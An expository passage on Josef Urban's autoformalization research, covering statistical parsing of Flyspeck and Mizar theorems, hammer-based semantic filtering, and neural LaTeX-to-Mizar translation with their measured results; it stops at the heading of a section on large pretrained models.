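# Josef Urban's work on autoformalization: translating informal mathematics into formal proofs

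## The problem and what Urban set out to do

Josef Urban is a Czech computer scientist who works on machine learning for theorem proving. He studied mathematics and then computer science at Charles University in Prague, where he received his PhD in 2004. He has since worked at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Czech Technical University in Prague and the University of Gothenburg. Since 2014 he and a small group of colleagues have worked on autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematics written for people into a language whose statements and proofs a program can check.

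Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, recalls that he "likely coined" the term "autoformalization" in this context, in a talk at the 2014 Conference on Intelligent Computer Mathematics. He credits Cezary Kaliszyk, a computer scientist then at the University of Innsbruck, with leading the first learning-based work on the problem alongside him.

### One formula, written twice

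Negate a real number twice and the number comes back. A mathematician writes this as --x = x and trusts the reader with the rest: that x is a real number, that the claim holds for every such x, and that the dashes mean negation. HOL Light, one of the programs that check formal proofs, needs all of that spelled out. Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil (2016), in *Semantic Parsing of Mathematics by Context-based Learning from Aligned Corpora*, print the full internal form of the theorem. It contains five function applications and nineteen pieces of type information, for a formula of five symbols. One negation sign alone becomes

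`Const "real_neg" (Tyapp "fun" (Tyapp "real") (Tyapp "real"))`

which means: the constant `real_neg`, a function that takes a real number and returns a real number. The other symbols get the same treatment.

| On paper | In HOL Light | Kind of object |
|---|---|---|
| (left unsaid) | `!`, "for all" | takes a property of real numbers, returns true or false |
| -- | `real_neg` | takes a real number, returns a real number |
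| = | `=` | takes two real numbers in turn, returns true or false |
| x | the variable `A0` | a real number |

HOL Light stores these parts as a parse tree, which shows what each symbol means and which part of the formula it applies to. Autoformalizing a statement means finding the correct parse tree for it.

Nobody would misread --x = x, but the dashes could stand for negation of an integer, a vector or a complex number, and a library has a separate constant for each. Grouping can also be ambiguous, as in `sin ( 0 * x ) = cos pi / 2`, one of the test inputs in Urban's slides *Learning-Assisted Theorem Proving and Formalization*. The right side could mean the cosine of π/2, which is 0, or half the cosine of π, which is −1/2. The left side is 0, so only the first reading makes the equation true, and a person picks it without noticing the ambiguity.

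### Proof assistants, libraries and hammers

HOL Light is a proof assistant. A person writes definitions, theorems and proofs in its language, and the program checks every step against fixed rules of inference. Mizar, Isabelle and Coq are also proof assistants. Each comes with a library of definitions and proved theorems that later proofs can cite. Writing formal proofs takes a great deal of work, since a proof described as obvious in a textbook may take pages.

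Automated theorem provers take over some of the labour by searching for a proof of a conjecture from a list of axioms. They search largely by brute force, and the search quickly becomes too large if the list is long. The Mizar library already held about 80,000 nontrivial facts in 2003, the year Urban first made it available to provers. A hammer gets around this problem by selecting the library facts most likely to matter and sending only those to the provers, together with the goal. In December 2013 Urban told Muehlhauser (2013), in the interview *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning*, that such methods could prove about 47% of the 14,000 small lemmas in Flyspeck. He pointed out that somebody first had to state each lemma in HOL Light. A hammer cannot process a sentence that is still in English and LaTeX (the typesetting language in which mathematicians write), and autoformalization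 was meant to close this gap.

Flyspeck is the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1611, says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the grocer's pyramid, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the conjecture in 1998 with 300 pages of argument and extensive computation. The proof was so complicated that Hales turned to a proof assistant to verify it. The formal version was finished in 2014, and Urban estimates that it has about 20,000 lemmas and took 20 to 30 person-years.

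Hales's formalization interested Urban because its by-product was an aligned corpus, a collection of informal statements paired with their formal versions. Hales had also written a book about the proof, and most of the concepts and lemmas in it have a counterpart in the HOL Light code. Programs that translate between human languages learn from this kind of corpus.

The Mizar library goes back to a 1973 talk by Andrzej Trybulec and had grown to 1,200 articles forty years later. Its maintainers publish the articles in a journal, and they spent more than two decades developing a program that turns Mizar text into readable LaTeX for it. Running the program on the whole library produces pairs of formal statements and informal-looking versions of them.

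In *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics* (2018), Qingxiang Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban counted only about 500 alignments between Flyspeck and its book, whereas English–German translators train on millions of sentence pairs. Mizar could supply far more pairs, but a program wrote the informal half of each. The group's early experiments still relied on such informalized statements because there was hardly any other data. A translator that does well on them has handled ambiguity, but not the habits of human authors.

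### The 2014 programme

According to Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil's *Automating Formalization by Statistical and Semantic Parsing of Mathematics* (2017), researchers had long considered the automatic parsing of informal mathematics "a hard or impossible task" and often cited earlier work, above all Claus Zinn's 2004 thesis, as a reason not to try. None of the leading proof assistants included a parser for ordinary mathematical writing. Their designers had focused on richer formal languages and left the translation to users.

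There were reasons for the pessimism. Mathematical prose can be as high-level as its author likes, and Urban conceded in the 2013 interview that a reader may need a long chain of reasoning just to parse a sentence. A program therefore needs mathematical knowledge to read mathematics, but it would get most of that knowledge by reading. Urban listed three things that had blocked progress: there were no annotated pairs to train on, no large store of background facts for filling the gaps that authors call obvious, and no prover strong enough to fill those gaps from such a store. He thought all three had changed a lot in the preceding years.

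In 2014 Kaliszyk, Urban, Jiří Vyskočil of the Czech Technical University and Herman Geuvers of Radboud University turned this diagnosis into a plan, *Developing Corpus-based Translation Methods between Informal and Formal Mathematics* (2014). It had three goals:

1. collect annotated informal/formal corpora suitable for training;
2. develop statistical translation methods aimed at formalization;
3. combine those methods with automated reasoning, as a "strong semantic component".

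The first two goals carry over what had worked for Google Translate. A program would extract the rules for reading mathematics from examples, so nobody would have to write them by hand. The third goal is specific to mathematics, because a formal statement can be tested mechanically, while there is no mechanical way to detect that a German-to-English translation is nonsense.

The first stage of testing is type checking, which establishes whether every function applies to the right kind of object and takes almost no computation. It rejects a reading of `sin ( 0 * x ) = cos pi / 2` that applies the real cosine to a complex number, but accepts both "cosine of π/2" and "half the cosine of π". In the second stage, a hammer tries to prove or refute each remaining candidate using everything in the library. The hammer can prove the equation with the cosine of π/2, and the other reading is false. Mathematicians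 seldom intend to state a false theorem, so a refuted reading is very probably wrong.

Neither type checking nor proof can establish that a formal statement is faithful, meaning that it says what the author meant. In the same example, some of the readings that HOL Light accepts take x to be a real number and others take it to be a natural number. Since 0 times x is 0 either way, both versions are true, and proving them doesn't show which one was intended. Proof is also too strict a test, because the hammer will usually fail to prove even a perfectly faithful translation of a hard theorem. Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil therefore ranked the readings statistically and used the checks to prune them.

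### Learning and checking in a loop

Urban wanted the filter that rejected bad translations to also improve the translator. In the 2014 plan, the program uses the annotations it has to predict how to disambiguate a text. Automated reasoning confirms or rejects the predictions, and the program adds the results to the knowledge it uses for its next predictions.

Urban had seen a loop of this kind work on a related problem, proving many theorems from one large library. As with hammers, the difficulty was choosing which facts to use. MaLARea, the Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning, dates from experiments in 2005 and 2006 and a 2007 workshop paper. It runs a prover over all the problems and learns from the resulting proofs which facts tend to help with which sort of conjecture. It then chooses facts afresh for the unsolved problems and runs the prover again. Each new proof is another training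 example, and even failures provide some information. Urban (2022), in *Combining Learning and Deduction over Formal Math Corpora*, calls this "infinite hammering".

MaLARea learns by preference from proofs that the prover found, even where the library already has a human proof. Human proofs are correct, but they often rely on steps that the prover cannot reproduce, so a learner trained on them picks up patterns that the prover cannot use.

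At the 2013 edition of CASC, the yearly competition for theorem provers, MaLARea solved 77% more problems than the runner-up in its division. A later system from Urban's group used the same alternation to guide the individual steps of a prover called E. Urban (2024) reports in *Some Combinations of Machine Learning and Theorem Proving* that the number of proofs rose from 14,933 to 25,397 on 57,880 problems from the Mizar library, with ten seconds of computing time per problem in both cases.

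Urban expected confirmed translations to help train a better translator. They would also enlarge the library, giving the provers more to work with and letting them fill larger gaps in the next text. "It might snowball faster and faster", he told Muehlhauser. He has also said that people are in a similar loop when they formalize mathematics.

The analogy with MaLARea is weaker than it sounds. MaLARea learns only from checked proofs, so it never trains on a mistake, but a translation can pass the checker and still be wrong if it misreads the original as a different statement that happens to be true. Once such a translation enters the corpus, the translator learns to repeat the misreading. The loop of training on confirmed translations therefore works only if these errors stay rare, and in 2014 nobody had data on how often they occurred.

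### Aims, forecasts and bets

Urban's ambitions extended well beyond textbooks. In *AI4REASON*, slides from about 2018 on his five-year project for the European Research Council, he asked whether machines could make all of mathematics and science computer-understandable, and whether they could understand, verify and explain every paper on arXiv, the preprint server. He extended the idea to law and transport, including proving that two Paris metro trains will never crash. He gave a time scale of "15 - 50 years, depending on our efforts". The project's official goal was automatic proof in large theories, and translation was only one line in the last of its five work packages.

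He was also willing to name dates. In the 2013 interview he called machine reading of most LaTeX-written mathematics textbooks "quite reachable within 20 years" and expected it to happen "unless we are really lazy". The next year, in a talk at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris, *Inductive and Deductive AI over Large Formal Libraries*, he showed a slide headed "Betting (putting money where my mouth is)". His later slides give the terms:

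- Within 20 years, provers will be able to prove automatically 80% of the top-level theorems in Mizar and Flyspeck, on the same hardware and the same versions of the libraries as in 2014, when the figure was about 40%.
- Within 10 years, the figure will be 60%.
- Within 25 years, computers will parse 50% of the top-level statements in LaTeX-written, MSc-level mathematics textbooks "automatically and with correct formal semantics".

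The *AI4REASON* slides also include an offer of 2:1 odds on reaching the 80% within 30 years. Neither those slides nor the ones from 2022 give the amount of money involved. Urban says only that he put "quite a bit" of his "poor Dutch postdoc" money into the bets, at a time when almost nobody applied machine learning to theorem proving. He says this in an email that Rute (2024) posted with his permission in *Percentage of Mizar theorems solved*. The 80% bet is due in 2034, and as of that email anyone could still bet against him.

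Urban's 2022 slides mark the 60% forecast as met in 2021, three years early. That is a little generous, since the email gives the fully automatic result as 58.4%, for Mizar alone. A higher figure of 75%, from the same year, was for proofs where people had already picked the relevant facts.

Only the textbook forecast concerns autoformalization. It is more cautious than the one Urban had given Muehlhauser a few months earlier, allowing five more years and predicting success on half of the statements rather than on most textbooks. It covers only statements, so a program could meet it without translating any proofs. But it also requires "correct formal semantics", which means the translations must be faithful, and no checker can certify that. The slides do not name the textbooks or say who would judge. The deadline is 2039, but by 2022 Urban was noting that progress "may be faster than I expected".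 In January 2026 he called his 25-year horizon "conservative" and thought most reasonably written textbooks might be formalized within the year.

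## Statistical parsing of Flyspeck theorems

Few of Urban's colleagues shared his optimism that a computer could turn informal mathematical texts into formal ones and verify them. He had been asking people who worked with proof assistants about this since 2000, and about four out of five said it was not possible. Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil mention this poll in *Learning To Parse on Aligned Corpora* and describe the group's first large experiment, from 2015. Over the next two years, the group improved the method and tried it on a second library.

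### Making informal statements out of formal ones

The group's eventual goal was to parse the LaTeX formulas in Hales's book on the Kepler conjecture. But according to *Developing Corpus-based Translation Methods between Informal and Formal Mathematics*, by 2014 it had matched only 250 to 400 of the book's theorems with their HOL Light versions, far too few for the most successful translation methods of the time.

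So the group worked backwards. They took formal theorems and wrote a program that strips out what a mathematician would leave unsaid. They began with 550 theorems about trigonometric functions, then moved to the whole of Flyspeck, about 22,000 theorems, partly because a critic could have dismissed the small set as a toy that they had tuned by hand. The program made these changes:

- It merged 72 overloaded symbols, so that `vector_add`, for example, became a plain `+`.
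- It printed 108 operators between their arguments, which turned `vector_add u v` into `u + v`.
- It dropped prefixes such as `real_`, `int_` and `complex_` from frequent symbols, along with similar markers, such as the "c" in `csin`, the complex sine.
- It deleted all brackets, all type annotations and the ten most common casts, which are functions that convert one kind of object into another. One cast alone, from natural numbers to real numbers, occurred 17,152 times.

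Afterwards, about 70 ambiguous symbols stood for some 200 exact ones. The theorem about double negation became `! A0 -- -- A0 = A0`. The sentences needed no manual annotation, because the formal original of each one was also its correct translation.

This method sacrificed realism, because the parser's input consisted of formulas with pieces missing and even kept the `!` for "for all". It contained no English prose and no proofs. A later survey, *Thinking Machines* (2025), calls such text "far from genuine human mathematics".

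### Learning a grammar from parse trees

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building expressions out of smaller ones. The rule `Num -> Num + Num` means that a number, a plus sign and another number form a number. `Num` is a category, while `+` is a symbol that appears in the formula. One category stands for a complete formula.

In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each rule also has a probability, namely how likely its category is to expand in that particular way. The probabilities of all the rules for one category add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Statistical Constituency Parsing*, a textbook chapter, give the simplest way to estimate them, which is to count rules in a collection of correct parse trees:

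P(A → β) = (number of times A expands to β) / (number of times A occurs)

The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it. When a formula has several possible trees, the parser ranks them by this product.

The group used the Cocke-Younger-Kasami (CYK) algorithm to find the trees. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, explain it as filling in a table, or chart, with one cell for every stretch of neighbouring symbols. The algorithm starts with single symbols and works up to longer stretches. It tries every point at which a stretch could split in two, looks up what it has already found for the two parts, and checks whether a rule joins them. When the table is finished, the cell for the whole formula holds the complete trees. Because the algorithm analyses each stretch only once, however many trees contain it, it can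 handle formulas with a very large number of readings. The 2015 parser took about four seconds per theorem to find the 20 most probable trees.

The results depend heavily on the choice of categories. HOL Light's own parse trees use only a handful of labels, such as `Const` for a constant and `Comb` for the application of one thing to another. Rules taken from those trees include `Comb -> Comb Comb`, which allows anything to apply to anything, and the number of possible trees explodes. Kaliszyk and colleagues therefore rewrote the trees so that the HOL type of each expression became its category. The double-negation theorem then yields rules like these:

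```
"(Type real)" -> real_neg "(Type real)"
"(Type bool)" -> "(Type real)" = "(Type real)"
```

Negating a real number gives a real number, and an equation between two real numbers gives a truth value, so the parser can no longer apply `real_neg` to a truth value. It can also handle expressions that are not in its training data. For example, if `u` is usually a real number in that data, the parser will give a high probability to reading `-- u` as the negation of a real number.

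Two other techniques helped. In the training trees, an extra label on each ambiguous symbol identified the exact constant it stood for. As the parser filled the chart, it rejected any combination that gave one variable two different types.

### Why the grammar fails on 1 * x + 2 * x

The method has a weakness that shows up in very simple formulas. Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil (2016), in *Improving Statistical Linguistic Algorithms for Parsing Mathematics*, illustrate it with `1 * x + 2 * x`. Suppose that the training data consist of this one formula with its correct tree, in which the two products come first and the addition last. The category `Num` occurs seven times in the tree, and counting gives these probabilities:

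| Rule | Times in the tree | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `Num -> Num + Num` | 1 | 1/7 |
| `Num -> Num * Num` | 2 | 2/7 |
| `Num -> 1` | 1 | 1/7 |
| `Num -> 2` | 1 | 1/7 |
| `Num -> x` | 2 | 2/7 |

(One more rule turns a `Num` into a complete formula. It has probability 1, so it makes no difference.)

Now the parser gets the same formula without brackets. If the addition comes last, there is one possible tree. If the first multiplication comes last, there are two, because `x + 2 * x` has two readings of its own. The same goes for the second multiplication and `1 * x + 2`. That makes five trees:

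```
(1 * x) + (2 * x)
1 * (x + (2 * x))
1 * ((x + 2) * x)
(1 * (x + 2)) * x
((1 * x) + 2) * x
```

Only the top one matches the training tree. But all five contain one addition, two multiplications, one 1, one 2 and two x's, so they all have the same probability:

1/7 × (2/7)² × 1/7 × 1/7 × (2/7)² = 16/7⁷ ≈ 0.00002

The grammar cannot learn that * binds tighter than +. More training data would change the fractions, but each tree would still multiply the same seven numbers, so the trees would remain tied. Types don't help either, since every part of the formula is a number.

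The same problem occurs in English. Jurafsky and Martin cite a corpus in which 91% of grammatical subjects are pronouns but only 34% of objects are. A plain probabilistic grammar has to give pronouns the same probability in both positions.

### Counting larger pieces of the tree

An ordinary grammar rule covers one node of a tree and its children, which Kaliszyk and colleagues call a subtree of depth 2. Their remedy was to count deeper subtrees as well. At depth 3, the training tree for `1 * x + 2 * x` contains an addition whose two arguments are both products:

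`Num -> (Num Num * Num) + (Num Num * Num)`

The parser treats this as an additional rule with its own probability. In the correct tree, it can replace three shallow rules, one for the addition and two for the multiplications, whose probabilities multiply to 1/7 × 2/7 × 2/7, or about 0.012. The parser uses the higher of this product and the deeper rule's probability. With a single training tree, the deeper rule's probability is much higher, and the correct reading moves to first place. The rule doesn't apply to the four wrong trees because none of them contains an addition of two products.

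The parser gives higher scores to trees that resemble its training data, and in a library of correct formulas those trees give * precedence over +. Strictly speaking, the parser still hasn't learned this precedence.

Whenever the parser completes a cell of the chart, it searches the stored subtrees for deeper matches and updates the probabilities. The Flyspeck experiments involved about half a million subtrees, which the group stored in a discrimination tree, a data structure from automated theorem proving. It holds each expression as a path of symbols, read from the top down, and expressions that begin with the same symbols share the beginning of their path. Lookup time grows only with the logarithm of the number of subtrees.

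In a trial on 11,911 formulas, the depth-3 version was 23% faster than the old one, although the group had expected the extra work to slow the parser down. It produced no tree for 631 formulas, compared with 818 for the old version. The parser keeps only its best candidates as it runs, and the deeper subtrees probably raise the ranking of correct partial trees that it would otherwise discard too early.

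This trial also shows that a lack of data was not the old grammar's only problem. The group tested the parser on formulas from its own training set, which included their correct trees. Even so, the depth-2 version ranked the correct tree in its top ten for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 58% for the depth-3 version.

### Results on unseen theorems

For the main evaluation, Kaliszyk and colleagues shuffled 21,695 Flyspeck theorems and divided them into 100 equal groups. They trained the parser on 99 groups, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every group. They counted a parse as correct if it matched the original formal statement.

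| Subtree depth | Correct parse in the top 20 | Average rank when found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 3.81 |
| 3 | 50.7% | 2.66 |
| 4 | 64.0% | 2.50 |
| 5 | 67.4% | 2.34 |
| 6 | 68.0% | 2.13 |
| 7 | 66.2% | 2.17 |

The 2015 system reached 39.4%, with an average rank of 9.34. Most of the later improvement appears by depth 4. The slight fall at depth 7 may be because such large pieces recur too rarely to give reliable counts.

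These scores are good, but the test is lenient. Someone still has to pick the right parse out of 20, and the shuffled library contained duplicates, so a test theorem could also appear in the training data. Without duplicates and definitions, the score falls from 68.0% to 63.1% at depth 6 and from 41.5% to 33.8% at depth 2, so the deeper subtrees look even more useful on the cleaner set.

### Provable but wrong

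The 2014 plan was to use semantic filtering to choose among candidate parses. Kaliszyk and Urban had already suggested using a Flyspeck hammer for this in *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck* (2012).

The group put the parser online together with HOL Light's type checker and their hammer, HOL(y)Hammer. For the earlier example, `sin ( 0 * x ) = cos pi / 2`, the system produced 16 readings, 11 of which passed the type check. The hammer proved the eight that contain the cosine of π/2.

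The filter did worse on the whole library. In the 2015 experiment, about three-quarters of the parse trees passed the type check, which left 302,329 distinct formulas. A prover ran for 30 seconds on each, using about 2,500 hours of processor time, and proved 23.5% of them. Kaliszyk and colleagues found that many of the proved formulas were provable only because the parser had parsed them incorrectly. For example, if a misplaced bracket in a theorem of the form "if A, then B" turns A into a condition that never holds, the implication is true whatever B is. The group suggested an extra check for impossible conditions but had not yet built it.

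The 2017 paper measures how often proof picked the right reading. The group ran HOL(y)Hammer on the 20 best parses of each of 17,018 theorems. It could use only facts that came earlier in Flyspeck, since otherwise it would probably have cited the theorem itself. With subtrees up to depth 6, the results were:

| Outcome | Theorems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The correct parse was in the top 20 | 10,735 | 63.1% |
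| The hammer proved at least one parse | 7,538 | 44.3% |
| The hammer proved the correct parse | 2,616 | 15.4% |
| The first parse it proved was the correct one | 2,064 | 12.1% |

A program that accepted the first provable reading would have accepted one for 7,538 theorems, and about 27% of those readings would have been correct. It would also have rejected most of the correct readings the parser found, because the hammer could prove only about a quarter of them.

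The 27% figure is somewhat harsh. Mathematicians write a * b * c without brackets because the grouping almost never matters, but a parser that chooses a different grouping produces a different formula from the original. Kaliszyk and colleagues proposed making the parser treat provably equal expressions as one, but they don't report how many "wrong" parses were harmless in this way.

Other provable parses were different theorems from the same library. Informalizing can erase the difference between two theorems. Without types, for example, the commutative law of addition is `x + y = y + x` for both real numbers and vectors. For 9.3% of the theorems, at least one parse was another library theorem, and for 4.2% such a parse was the first that the hammer proved. These parses are easy to prove because the hammer can often just cite the library. Kaliszyk and colleagues point out that they are also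 easy to filter out. Filtering makes sense for a text full of new results, but many statements in a textbook will already be in the library, and the filter would delete correct translations of them.

A stronger prover would not solve the problem, since it would prove more of the true but unintended readings as well as more of the correct ones. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in a current test for translations into Lean, another proof assistant. A translation passes this test if a prover can show that it and a trusted formal version imply each other. But any two theorems in the library imply each other, even "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", because the prover can prove each one separately. With two of the four prompts they tried, a language model proved both directions for about two in five non-equivalent pairs of statements.

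### The same parser on Mizar

In 2017 the group moved on to the Mizar library, whose language is closer to ordinary mathematical writing. In *System Description*, Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil report results for about 61,400 informalized theorems and definitions. Mizar is highly ambiguous. For example, its library defines or redefines the symbol + 143 times. Its types are also much harder to use as grammar categories than those of HOL Light, where each expression has exactly one type. A Mizar expression can be finite, natural and non-empty at once, and which of these properties matters depends on where the expression appears. The group gave every term the same category, `Set`, and relied on the deeper subtrees to exclude nonsensical parses.

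Parsing worked about as well on Mizar as it had on Flyspeck. With shallow rules alone, the correct parse was in the top 20 for 32.9% of the formulas and first for 13.0%. With subtrees of depth 4 to 8, the figures rose to 63.7% and 36.5%. In a harder version of the task that stayed closer to Mizar users' notation, they were 59.0% and 32.0%. Training could take thousands of minutes because the library contains roughly 100 million subtrees of those depths, but parsing a formula usually took less than a second.

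One example shows how the parser uses context. In "f * h is Homeomorphism of T", the star could mean function composition or one of several more specialized operations. The parser gave function composition a much higher probability, very likely because the training theorems use the star that way near the word "Homeomorphism". Replacing h with g raised the probability further, apparently because a theorem in the library uses the letters f and g.

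The Mizar experiment did not include a proving test. The group planned to add automated provers and to start parsing Mizar's proofs as well as its statements. They had considered neural networks but expected them to learn less efficiently. They preferred a grammar that they could build type checks and provers into directly.

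## Neural translation from LaTeX into Mizar

Within a year of the Mizar parsing experiment, the group turned to neural networks. Qingxiang Wang (University of Innsbruck), Kaliszyk and Urban took a Google program for translating between human languages and trained it to turn LaTeX sentences into Mizar. They describe the work in *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*.

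### A million sentence pairs

The group got its training pairs from the Mizar library's LaTeX program, which was mainly the work of Grzegorz Bancerek. For each mathematical notion, the program has a pattern for printing it. It then works out where to put brackets, when to use the plural and how to regroup conditions. This is what it does with one theorem about sets:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Mizar | `X c= Y & Y c= Z implies X c= Z;` |
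| In print | If X ⊆ Y ⊆ Z, then X ⊆ Z. |
| LaTeX code | `If $X \subseteq Y \subseteq Z$, then $X \subseteq Z$.` |

The LaTeX has a single chain of inclusions, which Mizar splits into two statements joined by "and" (`&`). A translator going back to Mizar therefore has to write the first Y twice as well as swap symbols.

Bancerek's original program translated theorems and definitions but not proofs. The group modified a newer version that also printed the statements inside proofs, and used the line and column of each formula to match it with its LaTeX. This gave them 1,056,478 pairs. Only 605,232 of these are distinct, because the same routine steps appear in many proofs.

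### How the network translates

The network has two halves, an encoder for the LaTeX and a decoder for the Mizar. Both work with tokens, which are single words, symbols or brackets. A translation goes like this:

1. The network looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each LaTeX token. Training sets these numbers.
2. The encoder goes through the tokens in order. It keeps another vector, called its state, and after each token it computes a new state from the old state and the token's vector. The final state therefore depends on the whole sentence.
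3. The decoder starts from this final state. It computes a probability for each of the 16,793 tokens in the Mizar vocabulary and outputs the most probable one.
4. The decoder uses that token to update its own state, then computes the next set of probabilities. It stops when the most probable token is an end-of-sentence marker.

If x is the LaTeX sentence and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the Mizar tokens, the network gives the whole translation the probability

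P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In training, the program measures the probability the network gave each correct token, then slightly adjusts all the numbers in the network to make those tokens more probable. The group did this 12,000 times with 128 pairs at a time, or about one and a half passes through the training data.

This design forces everything the decoder knows about the sentence through one vector. An addition called attention removes the bottleneck by saving the encoder's state at every token: h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. Before each output token, the network compares the decoder's state with each saved state and computes a score sᵢ for it. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

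aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weighted average a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ then helps determine the next token. In the theorem about sets, the network can put a large weight on the LaTeX `Y` both times it outputs a `Y`.

The network is given no grammar, so it can output any string of tokens, including one with an unclosed bracket or a meaningless combination of types, whereas the Flyspeck parser could build only the trees that its rules allowed. However, the network can translate sentences that mix English with formulas, and nobody has to choose grammatical categories for it.

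### Results on a hundred thousand test sentences

Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban kept back 105,247 pairs for testing and compared 39 trained models. They varied seven settings:

- the formula for updating the state;
- the type of attention, if any;
- the number of layers;
- the size of the state (the number of "units");
- the method for adjusting the numbers in training;
- whether the encoder also went through the sentence backwards;
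- whether there were shortcuts between layers.

A translation counted as correct only if it was identical to the original Mizar sentence.

| Model | Correct, all test sentences | Correct, sentences not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 128 units, no attention | 38.12% | 13.43% |
| 128 units, best type of attention | 57.68% | 37.64% |
| 1,024 units (best model) | 65.73% | 47.77% |
| 2,048 units | 56.66% | 33.85% |
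| At least one of the 39 models | 79.17% | 66.70% |

Attention made a large difference, especially on new sentences. The best model took 11 hours to train on ordinary processors. The drop at 2,048 units may be due to overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely and does worse on others.

The headline figure of 65.73% overstates performance on new sentences, because 54.3% of the LaTeX test sentences also appeared in the training data. On the rest, the best model got slightly under half right. The 39 models together could reach at most 79.17%, and only with some way of recognizing the correct output among the wrong ones.

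The scoring was too harsh in another respect, because Mizar has many ways to say the same thing. For example, `for x st P(x) holds Q(x)` means the same as `for x holds P(x) implies Q(x)`, but only one of them can match the original. The group looked through the translations marked wrong and found many that were correct in meaning. They left counting these, by having provers test for equivalence, to future work.

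They also used BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. It measures how many short runs of tokens in a translation also occur in the reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Scores range from 0 to 100, and typical scores for human languages at the time were between 25 and 41.

BLEU is a poor guide to mathematical meaning, as one of the paper's own examples illustrates. The theorem says that if two sequences converge, the limit of their sum is the sum of their limits:

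`seq1 is convergent & seq2 is convergent implies lim ( seq1 + seq2 ) = ( lim seq1 ) + ( lim seq2 ) ;`

After 8,000 training steps, the network produced this:

`seq1 is convergent & seq2 is convergent implies lim seq1 = lim seq2 + lim seq2 ;`

Every token in the output also occurs in the correct version, and the first nine are in the right places. But the output means that the limit of any convergent sequence is twice the limit of any other, which is absurd. A thousand training steps earlier, the network had produced the right theorem with different names for the sequences, which would have been wrong under exact matching. After 12,000 steps, the translation was perfect.

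### Learning without aligned pairs

The obvious next question was how to get beyond sentences written by Bancerek's program. Wang, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar*, tried methods that need no aligned pairs for training, only a pile of LaTeX and a separate pile of Mizar. Chad Brown, a logician at the Czech Technical University, had joined the group for this work. They compared three models:

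- NMT, the supervised model from 2018, which learns from aligned pairs.
- UNMT, an unsupervised model. It first learns to repair sentences after a program has shuffled and deleted some of their words. Then it translates a Mizar sentence into rough LaTeX and learns to recover the original Mizar from that, and does the same in the other direction.
- XLM, which works like UNMT but has an extra stage at the start, called pretraining. A program hides some of the tokens in ordinary sentences and the model learns to fill them in.

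The first dataset was the million synthetic pairs from 2018. The next two introduced human-written text to the neural experiments, taken from ProofWiki, a website where volunteers had written up more than 26,000 theorems with proofs. The full ProofWiki dataset had 198,801 sentences from the website and the million Mizar sentences, with the two sets not aligned. A smaller version covered only topology and lattice theory. Bancerek had matched 470 ProofWiki theorems with Mizar by hand, which supplied 330 aligned pairs for validation and testing.

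| Model | Synthetic: exact matches | Synthetic: BLEU | ProofWiki: exact matches | ProofWiki topology: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMT | 65.2% | 70.9 | not tested | not tested |
| UNMT | 26.8% | 27.1 | 0% | 4.0 |
| XLM | 34.1% | 43.6 | 0% | 7.9 |

Impressively, XLM translated a third of the synthetic sentences exactly without training on a matched pair. Both unsupervised models failed on human-written text. XLM came within two token changes of the right answer on just one of the 131 ProofWiki test sentences, and UNMT on none. Training on the full ProofWiki dataset gave even lower BLEU scores than training on the topology part.

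Some of this failure comes from the test. One ProofWiki statement begins "Let T = (S, τ) be a topological space" and then refers to a countable subset of S. The Mizar version requires T to be non-empty, which the ProofWiki statement doesn't, and has no separate name for S. Even a system that understood the English perfectly would have to guess these conventions to get an exact match. Still, with BLEU scores below 8, the outputs were far from correct.

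There were too few ProofWiki pairs to train NMT on, but the group could have trained it on the synthetic pairs and then tested it on ProofWiki. They report no such test, so the paper doesn't show how well the most successful model translates human writing.

### Adding a type checker

The earlier neural experiments had no semantic filtering. Checking a lone Mizar sentence is awkward because someone with expertise must first declare which parts of the library it relies on. Wang and colleagues therefore made a fourth dataset, of 53,994 pairs, for translating Mizar statements into TPTP, a standard language for automated provers. Both languages are formal, so this tested the method more than it tested autoformalization.

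Brown and his colleagues built a type checker, the Elaborator, that also fills in what ordinary notation leaves out. For example, the full form of f(x) in this setting includes the function's domain and codomain as well as f and x. If f is a function from A to A and x is an element of A, the Elaborator infers that the domain and codomain are both A. If it can't find suitable types, it rejects the formula.

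They put the Elaborator in a loop with the network:

1. The network produces several likely translations of each statement.
2. The Elaborator discards those that fail the type check.
3. Existing software translates the remaining formulas back into Mizar.
4. The new pairs join the training data, and the network trains again.

This is a small version of the loop that Urban had wanted since 2014, and step 3 avoids its main danger. If the network translates a statement into a formula that passes the type check but means something else, the software writes a new Mizar sentence to match that formula, so the mistake still yields a correct pair. This only works when a program can already translate reliably in the reverse direction.

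The gains were modest. Exact matches on 2,000 test statements rose from 2.05% in the first round to 5.15% in the fourth, then slipped to 4.45% in the fifth. The paper says the first three rounds doubled the exact matches while adding only 16.41% to the training data, but its table shows 2.00% in round three. The share of outputs within one token change of the right answer did double by then, from 9.7% to 20.9%. Without a control run that added data but skipped the type check, it's hard to say how much the Elaborator contributed.

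BLEU was most misleading here. It rose from 42.3 to 88.7 by the third round, well above NMT's 70.9 on the synthetic pairs, but 98% of the translations were still not exact matches.

### Large pretrained models

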